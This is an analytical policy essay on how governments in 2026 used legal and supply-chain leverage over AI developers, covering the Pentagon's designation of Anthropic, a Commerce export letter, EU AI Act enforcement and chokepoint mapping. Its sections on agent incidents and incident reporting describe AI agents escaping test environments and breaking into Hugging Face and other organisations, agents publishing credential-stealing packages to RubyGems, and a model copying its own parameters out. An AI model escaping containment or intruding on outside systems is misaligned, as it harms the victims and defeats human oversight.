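The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that the company had offered exceptions at a meeting in December, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to that. In a remark to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in one military operation, and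 the department took this as a sign that the company might interfere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. Amodei offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers.

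On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the DPA to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. The court later cited the DPA proposal as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, which weakened the supply-chain threat.

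The Pentagon never used the DPA against Anthropic, and nobody knows whether it would have worked. In 2020 the government used the Act to have its orders for medical supplies filled before other customers' orders. Anthropic also already sold Claude, but the Pentagon wanted it on terms the company had refused. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. An order to retrain Claude would probably have been even harder to justify under a law about industrial production.

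Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced the federal ban on Anthropic's technology on social media. He gave agencies that needed time six months to stop using it. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

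Several agencies cut off access to Claude that same day. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the announcements meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stayed in place.

### Two statutes and two rulings

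Hegseth formally designated Anthropic afterwards, on 3 March, under two statutes that Anthropic distinguished in its court filings. A 2010 statute covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology that agencies buy more generally. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes the 2018 Act as rarely used. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under that Act, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there as well as in San Francisco.

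| | 2010 statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | In advance, unless national security is urgent |
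| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Final ruling so far | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In early rulings, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation made under the 2010 statute, along with the president's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, but the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering in military procurement during an active conflict. A defence contractor that used Claude therefore had to work out which of two nearly identical designations applied to it.

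On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. In her reading, the 2010 statute deals with covert acts and hacking, and a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It did not explain to Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered. Its regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The day after Hegseth made the designation, Michael emailed the company that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

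A month later the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic, by its own account, builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He wrote that the department could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

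Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. "Any person" includes an American company with no hostile intentions, while "an adversary" probably does not. The word "manipulate" also mattered. The majority gave it a neutral dictionary meaning, to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and decided that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The quotation is from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article by a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

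Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by people who wanted to do harm, and that under the majority's reading a company becomes a security risk simply by enforcing contract terms that the Pentagon considers too strict. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that what legislators said at the time supports her. Her reading also fits the rest of the list, because sabotage and malicious insertion are hostile acts and "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is another act of the same kind. The phrase "any person" supports the majority, since Congress chose it in 2018 after writing "an adversary" eight years earlier. Both readings seem possible, and a lawyer advising the Pentagon in 2025 could not have predicted the vote with confidence.

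Wording explains only part of the split, because the two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which would violate the First Amendment. She relied on their own words, including Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. These accounts of the same officials' motives are hard to reconcile. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, while the D.C. Circuit was satisfied with a chance to respond afterwards.

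This may be partly because the courts were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the social media posts, the ban on contractors and a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act. If Hegseth had used the 2018 Act and posted nothing, he would have had the same power over Pentagon purchases and given Anthropic much less evidence of retaliation.

Neither ruling is secure. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the ruling in San Francisco (as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse expects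 it to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed against Lin's March suspension order, and both parties agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The press does not seem to have reported an appeal against Lin's August judgment.

### What the Pentagon found out

The government conceded in court that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had no legal basis. This was barely a discovery, because any procurement lawyer could have told Hegseth so before he posted the ban.

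The designation was also much narrower than the announcement had suggested. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note on a law firm's website, the Justice Department told the San Francisco court that, under the 2010 statute, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could even use Claude, under a general licence, to write software that would go into a national security system. Customers who had panicked in early March could not have known this, because the government explained the limits only when it had to defend the designation in court.

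In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said the danger was that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems or see what the department asks it. Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later, and discussed only the risk of tampering with future versions. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before they use it, so the department's engineers could presumably have explained all this in February.

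Anthropic's response was the only part of the dispute that nobody could have looked up beforehand. Hegseth's ultimatum rested on the assumption that the company would sooner give up two restrictions than lose the government's business and frighten its other customers, but Anthropic went to court. Its refusal is limited evidence of how it would respond to longer pressure, because the full set of measures lasted only 27 days, from the announcements to Lin's suspension order. Anthropic may have held out partly because it expected a judge to step in, and it might have given in after a year of lost contracts.

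Parts of the government also continued to deal with Anthropic. The company announced a new model, Mythos, on 7 April, and ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency and NASA began using it at around the same time, according to news reports that the San Francisco court cites. The Pentagon got Claude out of its supply chain, which it could mostly have done by declining to buy it, but it did not get the clause it wanted.

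### The export letter of June

Trump's 2 June executive order on early access to new models left AI developers free to decline. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5. It issued an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell one company that a named export now needs a licence.

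The department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. Normally the department publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and companies check whether their products are on it. The department can bypass the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, which binds only that company, takes effect at once and requires no consultation. It had sent such letters to Nvidia in 2022, to restrict sales of its best chips to China, and to makers of chip-design software in 2025. Exporters therefore knew the power well, but using it to control who may talk to an AI model seems to have been new.

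The rule was based on nationality, while most internet services sort their users by location. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, export law treats it as an export to France, called a deemed export. A chip company can comply with such a rule because it employs a known number of engineers and can check their immigration papers.

An AI developer that sells to the public can see roughly where a connection comes from, but it can't tell a French citizen in Chicago from an American one. A business customer may have thousands of employees using one account, and other companies build Claude into products whose users Anthropic doesn't deal with directly. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it could comply only by taking both models offline for everyone, including Americans.

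Whether the letter was lawful depends on whether access to a model is an export at all. The argument that it is not an export is that nothing controlled leaves the country. A user in Lyon types a question and gets text back, while the model stays on the company's servers. In 2009 the department advised that selling computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology, such as advanced chips in a data centre, under export law, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought existing law did not cover it. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule controlling the most advanced models, but it covered the trained parameters rather than conversations with the model, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

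A defender of the letter could reply that the text a model produces may itself be the problem. An engineer needs a licence to email controlled technical data to a foreign customer, and it would be odd if a model could send the same data freely. This is a good reason to control some of a model's answers, but a weaker one for controlling access to the whole model, since most answers are about things like recipes and spreadsheets. The department would also have to argue that nobody can know in advance which answers a model will give, so the only way to control the dangerous ones is to control the model. A court might accept that, but it would be stretching a law written for things that cross borders.

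Anthropic would also have had a harder time challenging an export-control decision in court than it had against the Pentagon. In San Francisco, it won several of its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts strike down unreasonable decisions by federal agencies. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of that law. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but it cannot challenge a decision just because the department failed to give good reasons for it.

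Because the department withdrew the letter after 18 days, the next developer to receive one will have no ruling on the question to rely on.

Until June, officials did not know how quickly such a letter would work. The Pentagon had spent months demanding a change to a contract and ended up in two courts, but when the Commerce Department sent a letter, Anthropic withdrew a model that had been on sale for three days. The two demands were very different, because Anthropic could comply with the letter for a few weeks without giving up anything it considered a matter of principle, and it could expect to put the model back on sale. The episode shows that a government can get a model taken down for a short time, but it is little evidence of whether a developer would accept a permanent ban.

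Officials also learned that they could not limit the letter's effect to foreigners. It shut out American customers as well, and harming itself in this way makes a government reluctant to use a power twice. A short conversation with Anthropic's engineers in May could have revealed this problem, which may not last. A developer that has had to switch off its best product for 18 days has a good reason to start checking its users' nationality, and once it can do that, a second letter would do the government less harm and be easier to send.

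### Europe's wait for access

That spring, European officials went weeks without access to Anthropic's Mythos, the model they were worried about. Anthropic had first offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work, and had briefed senior American officials before the model left the company.

The Commission could ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, but it had no legal way to require it. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but legislators had delayed the Commission's power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, and Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale anywhere.

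The enforcement date had been in the published text since 2024, so anyone who read it could have worked out that a worrying model might arrive during the year when the rules applied but nobody could enforce them. Readers could not have learned from the text how a developer would treat the EU in the meantime. Anthropic had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with European regulators, who would soon have power over it, but the EU still had to wait.

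Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, have it withdrawn, or fine the company. These legal powers are considerable, but the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. If one evaluation took nine people three months, the unit could complete at most 16 a year, with no allowance for illness or other work. That may be enough to examine the most important models once, but it would leave little time for emergencies or for checking whether a developer had fixed the problems found in the first evaluation.

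### The agent incidents and the research exemption

The first test of the new powers came from events that began before the powers took effect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments. An OpenAI agent entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model entered those of three outside organisations.

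Both companies gave the Commission's AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific advisers that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name them. One subject of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

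*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December, though it could wait until January. Officially, the Commission confirmed only that it had received the companies' replies and was assessing them. It also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organisations based in the EU.

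The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does on a model before putting it on the market. Legislators included the exemption because they did not want to regulate every laboratory experiment. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean very little if everything done during development were exempt. But the duty applies to companies that have a model on the market, and a lawyer for OpenAI or Anthropic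 could argue that it covers the development of that model, not of an unreleased successor.

Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on which models the companies were testing. If a model was already on sale in Europe, the tests did not come before its release, so the exemption should not apply. The companies have a much stronger argument if the model was a prototype.

The Act also withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An agent that enters a real company's computers has reached the real world, but a test that was supposed to stay inside the laboratory fits this definition awkwardly. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that a test happens either inside a laboratory or outside one, and they did not provide for a test that starts inside and leaves.

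By early December the Commission had used only its mildest powers, so it had learned little. It knew that voluntary disclosure had not given it what it needed and that both companies would answer a formal request, but it did not know whether a court would let it investigate internal testing or whether its small evaluation unit could check what the companies told it.

The Commission also did not know whether its strongest threat, cutting off access to the European market, suited the problem. That threat matters to a developer that wants to sell a model in Europe. But a developer can test an unreleased model in California without selling anything in Europe, and the agent can still reach a European server. The Commission could threaten to restrict the company's other models, but those might comply with the Act, and restricting them would also hurt European businesses that rely on them.

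## Listing the legal powers a government already has

Most of the legal questions in the disputes of 2026 depended on texts that had been public for years. The easiest way to look for leverage in advance is to read those texts and list the powers they contain. This takes a few lawyers and some time, and no company has to cooperate.

### How to build the list

Whoever compiles the list starts with an action the government might need to take, such as seeing a model before release, pausing the release, halting a training run or withdrawing a model already on sale. They then search existing law for any power that would allow it. The search includes laws on other subjects, because few federal statutes mention AI models. For each power, they record who holds it, what triggers it, how fast it works and how a company could challenge it.

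In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) list legal powers the US government already has. They work with the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. The table arranges some of their findings by action.

| Action | Power | Holder | Trigger | Speed | Likely challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a model | DPA, section 705 | President, through the Commerce Department | A need for information to serve national defence | Months, on the one occasion the government used it for AI | Past uses were one-off industry surveys |
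| Pause a release | Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | Risk of a prohibited military or weapons use | Immediate | Free speech |
| Halt a training run | DPA, Title I: an order to put other work first | President, through six agencies | A judgement that national defence requires it | Unknown | Nobody has used it this way |
| Withdraw a model | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An unfair or deceptive practice | Slow, through a case or settlement | A consumer law fits security risks badly |

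The power in the last row has precedent in several privacy cases, where FTC settlements made companies delete models they had built from illegally collected data. It would still be a poor choice in an emergency. In their 2026 guide, Curl and Rozenshtein point out that some harms, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure, leave little time to respond, so a power that works only after a lawsuit may come too late.

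### Eleven kinds of power

Bullock and colleagues rank eleven kinds of authority by relevance. The Defense Production Act comes first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer-protection powers. The six ranked lower are reviews of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright, antitrust, the laws against biological and chemical weapons, and a programme that controls dangerous pathogens.

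Some of the lower entries are strange. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on nuclear weapon design, so a model that could work out such data from public sources might arguably need a permit. A clause in the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in a national emergency, shut down certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, which could arguably include the computers in a data centre. No president has used the clause.

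Copyright law is a more serious threat to AI developers. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work infringed, and the book collection that OpenAI allegedly used for its early models held over 100,000 works, so damages could in theory exceed $15 billion. A court could also order a company to stop training on copyrighted material, which might halt large training runs for a while. But authors and publishers bring these cases, so a government that wanted a halt would have to wait for one of them to sue and win.

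The survey errs on the side of including too much, but it still concludes that the government could not build a full licensing system for frontier AI out of existing law.

Curl and Rozenshtein's guide starts with the harm a policy should prevent and the group in the AI economy best placed to prevent it. This makes it a good check on a list of powers, though not a substitute for one. For example, it would remind someone who had searched only for powers over developers to look at cloud companies too. The 2024 survey found a proposed rule that would have made those companies verify and report on their foreign customers.

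### Checking the surveys against 2026

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the clearest success of listing existing powers. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) urged officials to debate the Act's use for AI early, so that they would not discover its gaps only when they needed it. Baker, a former chief judge of a military appeals court, expected disputes over the power to allocate goods and services. The first open issue in the paper was whether the Act requires companies to accept new government contracts.

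Hegseth's threat against Anthropic raised almost the same issue nearly five years later. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains why it was hard to settle. The Act applies more clearly to products a company already sells than to new ones. The Pentagon could describe Claude without usage restrictions as the same model on different terms, while Anthropic could describe it as a product it didn't offer to anyone.

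Some agencies believe the Act lets them demand products that a company does not ordinarily make. Baker, whom Rozenshtein quotes, answers that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to give them that power. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, but the department can require the company to accept it anyway.

Bullock and colleagues also put the DPA at the top of their list, but they imagined a government using it to slow a developer down, perhaps by reserving chips for companies that met safety conditions. Hegseth instead wanted a developer to remove restrictions. Both demands would rest on the same part of the Act, but organising the list around safety made demands like Hegseth's easy to overlook.

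LawAI's survey was right about the power behind the export letter but only partly right about its weakness. LawAI described is-informed letters two years before Anthropic received one, and thought export controls would likely be used in new ways for AI in the near future. It asked whether the Commerce Department could stop a developer from making a dangerous model public. It saw the First Amendment as the main obstacle, because courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software. It also noted that export rules generally do not cover published software, so they probably would not apply to open-weight models after release.

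In June 2026 lawyers argued mostly about whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The survey did not raise this question, although the relevant material was available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the House of Representatives voted in 2024 to close this gap and passed another such bill in January 2026.

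The department could answer that access amounts to a slow release of the technology, because a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably should not make a chatbot's answers one.

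A careful entry for the letter's trigger would also have shown that the order was broader than a regulation the letter cited. The regulation concerned military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce secretary warned Anthropic that such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, these letters usually concern particular customers, and the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The letter also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology, which may fit a broad order better.

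The list also helps officials compare alternative powers. The president's main emergency power over international commerce does not extend to "informational materials", and according to the 2024 survey, it was unclear whether this exception covered model parameters. Two years later, the Harvard Law Review essay cited the same exception as a reason sanctions would have been an even weaker basis for the order than export law. An official with the survey at hand could have ruled out sanctions, or at least marked them as doubtful, in a few minutes.

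The survey's worst omission is the supply-chain-risk designation. It has no section on either of the statutes that Hegseth used, although both were already in force. The most likely reason is that the survey's purpose was to find ways to track and license AI, and excluding a supplier does neither.

They came close in their section on federal contracts, where they suggested that the government could forbid its contractors from doing business with companies that ignored safety conditions. They thought such a clause would probably survive in court. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was far broader, and he announced it without the procurement rules that might have supported a narrower one.

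The survey covers only American law, so it can't be judged on the EU's research exemption. A list of the Commission's powers would have revealed the exemption, because legislators wrote it into the Act. Its scope is harder to determine, and lawyers still disagree about the related question of whether the Act covers a model before it goes on sale. Some argue that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of development, and that only enforcement has to wait until launch.

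| Lever or gap | Did a survey name it beforehand? | Did it foresee the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| DPA threat | Yes, Baker in 2021 and Bullock and colleagues in 2024 | Mostly: Baker asked about compelled contracts |
| Export letter | Yes, Bullock and colleagues in 2024 | Partly: free speech, but not whether access is an export |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | No | No |
| EU research exemption | Outside the 2024 survey, which covers US law | Not applicable |

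The American results are better than chance, but not by as much as two hits out of three suggests, because a survey that includes every half-plausible power will contain many of the ones officials later try. The ranking is better evidence, since the government threatened to use the first power on the list and used the second.

Even a correct entry goes out of date. The 2024 survey gives September 2025 as the DPA's expiry date. By February 2026 Congress had extended it to September 2026, and in October the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of new funding under the Act. The survey also records that the Commerce Department was using the DPA to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, but the government has since rescinded the executive order behind that requirement.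 State law changes even faster. States enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count, so a list of state powers would need revising every year.

### The gap in AI Act incident reporting

Officials cannot use a power against an incident they never hear about, so the list should also include the duties that bring them information. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that this duty, read literally, probably did not apply to the breach at Hugging Face.

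The trouble lies in a definition. Legislators first drafted the Act for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but left the definition of a serious incident as it was. It covers four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
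- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But EU law does not class Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and "property" in this definition seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage.

The Commission had noticed the mismatch, and in its guidelines it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches. One of its examples is a model that copies its own parameters out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains a similar duty. Neither document binds a court, so a developer could still defend the literal definition.

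Whether the Act applies may also depend on which models were involved. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part too, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part. This seems reasonable, but the argument would not apply to an incident that involved only unreleased models.

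OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not an earlier incident. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident.

California's law has a similar gap. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's parameters, or a loss of control over the model, only if it causes death or injury. LawAI proposes that the state list events a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls, and require a report whether or not anyone is harmed. For Europe, it suggests clearer guidelines and perhaps some protection from penalties for companies that report, as in aviation.

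A lawyer could have found all this without a real breach by inventing a case in which a model hacks a company, comparing it with the four outcomes, and seeing that none clearly applied.

### How large an AI Act fine is

A list of powers should also record how large each penalty can be, because an enforceable penalty may be too small to matter. The AI Act caps a fine on the developer of a general-purpose model at 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with steady revenue, 3 per cent equals about 11 days of turnover. It equals far fewer days of current turnover if the company is growing quickly, because the cap is based on the previous year.

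Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 puts its revenue at $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about $16.8 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Suppose the Commission had fined it at the end of that quarter, and that every quarter of 2025 had brought in $1.4 billion, which makes $5.6 billion for the year. Then

largest fine = 3% × $5.6 billion = $168 million

current income = $16.8 billion ÷ 92 days = $183 million a day.

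The largest possible fine would have been about 22 hours of Anthropic's income. The estimate for 2025 is rough, but even if the true figure were twice as high, the fine would be less than two days' income. The alternative of €15 million doesn't matter here, because Anthropic takes in that much in two or three hours.

The Commission could fine Anthropic more if it waited until January, because the cap on a 2027 fine would depend on 2026 revenue. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, those two quarters alone would raise the cap to about $1 billion, or five and a half days of revenue. A developer that cared only about money might well pay that to avoid delaying an important model, so the Commission's power to restrict sales in Europe probably matters more than its power to fine.

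### Judges and officials

Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate whether any of the powers on their list would survive in court, because that depends on how a government uses them. The Anthropic designation supports their reasoning, since officials' online posts helped lead the two courts to different conclusions. Someone compiling a list can note that a company might claim retaliation, but can't predict how a secretary will word an announcement two years later, and may not foresee who will sue. For example, a company called Legion Legaltech filed one of the challenges to the export letter on 23 June.

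The survey estimated how likely officials were to use each power. It rated an aggressive use of the DPA's Title I as unlikely, because recent administrations had been cautious with it even during the pandemic. Hegseth threatened such a use 19 months later. Party politics would not have predicted this any better, since Republicans had called President Biden's much milder use of the same Act overreach. Strictly speaking, the forecast has not failed, because the Pentagon never carried out the threat.

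The export letter would have been just as hard to predict from the statutes. According to Freifeld, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Three days after the release, with the law unchanged, officials sent the letter, citing a way around the model's safeguards.

Officials can also get results from a power that might fail in court. "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", Baker writes in a passage quoted by Rozenshtein. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic, though it is hard to know whether fear of the DPA influenced them. Publishing a list of powers may weaken this pressure, because developers' lawyers will learn from it which threats the government would struggle to defend.

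## Mapping the supply chain for chokepoints

Officials can learn from a list of legal powers what they may do to a developer, but not how much those actions would matter to it. To learn that, they need to map the developer's suppliers, the suppliers' suppliers, and the governments with authority over each. The useful companies on that map may be ones that have never trained a model, such as a Dutch machine builder or a Korean memory maker.

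### Making the map

Mapping starts with the developer and works backwards through its suppliers. A developer rents computing capacity from cloud companies, which buy electricity and accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips beside the processor that feed it data. The factories that make the processors use lithography machines to project patterns onto silicon, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. For each tier, the map shows the suppliers' market shares, how long a customer would need to replace them, what stocks the customer could use in the meantime, and which state has jurisdiction.

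| Tier | Main suppliers | Time to replace | Stocks | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML: all EUV machines | Ten years or more | Installed machines last for years, with servicing | Netherlands, and the US through American parts |
| Fabrication | TSMC: about 70% of contract chipmaking, about 90% of the most advanced | Three to four years for a new factory | A few months of chips in production | Taiwan, and the US through American tools |
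| Memory | SK Hynix: over half; Samsung and Micron: nearly all the rest | Two to three years | Small, as makers sell output in advance | South Korea, US |
| Accelerators | Nvidia: about 60% of AI computing power; Google and Amazon: much of the rest | Months to years | Installed chips, useful for about five years | US |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google: about 60% of the general market | Weeks to months | None | The operator's home state and the host state |
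| Power | The local utility; three makers of large gas turbines | Years for a new connection or turbine | A day or two of generator fuel | Local and national regulators |

The shares are rounded estimates for 2025. That column is the easiest to fill because market analysts publish such figures every quarter. The times and stocks are much rougher, but they matter more in a confrontation. A monopolist whose product lasts ten years has little leverage over a customer who bought one last month, unless the product needs regular repairs. ASML's machines need them, so a government would hurt a chipmaker sooner by stopping ASML from servicing the machines than by stopping new sales.

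The map can also leave out a chokepoint if it doesn't go back far enough. Anthropic has built software that moves its work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which Forlini reports makes it less dependent on any one supplier. An official who traced the supply chain only as far as the cloud companies would conclude that Anthropic had spread its risks well, and would miss that TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips.

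Jurisdiction is harder to record than a company's address, because more than one country can have authority over the same company. ASML is Dutch, but it makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and the United States claims authority over many foreign products that contain American technology. Data centres raise the same problem. After the export letter of June 2026, the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warned that hosting computers in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop the United States from cutting off access. It gave the example of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. For a cloud company, the map should record both the country where the machines are and the country whose orders the operator obeys.

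### Why some suppliers become hubs

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why so much of the world's business runs through so few companies. The two political scientists, who studied mainly finance and the internet, describe an economy as a network of nodes, such as banks or computers, joined by ties. Some nodes have far more ties than others, and newcomers tend to connect to those.

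Hubs form for several reasons. A bank gets more use from a payment network that other banks have already joined. Sending messages through one centre is cheaper than maintaining links with everybody. A company in the middle also handles more business than its rivals, so it learns faster. Once a hub exists, a challenger needs a better product and must persuade many customers to switch at the same time. Governments later discover that they can use the hubs businesses built to save money.

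A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies used SWIFT to do both. Farrell and Newman stress that a government needs suitable domestic institutions as well as a hub on its territory. In their account, the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off the internet.

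Under the theory, chokepoints are likely wherever each new customer makes a supplier cheaper, better or harder to leave. Chip factories fit this pattern because they cost tens of billions of dollars and their engineers improve with practice. So does Nvidia, since programmers learn its software because other programmers already use it. Electricity generation fits badly because one power station's output is as good as another's, and the chokepoint there is the local grid connection.

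Cloud companies are a promising source of information about AI developers. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, as Forlini reports. A government with access to the cloud companies' records could notice a large training run in its first days, which would be useful even if the government had no power to stop it.

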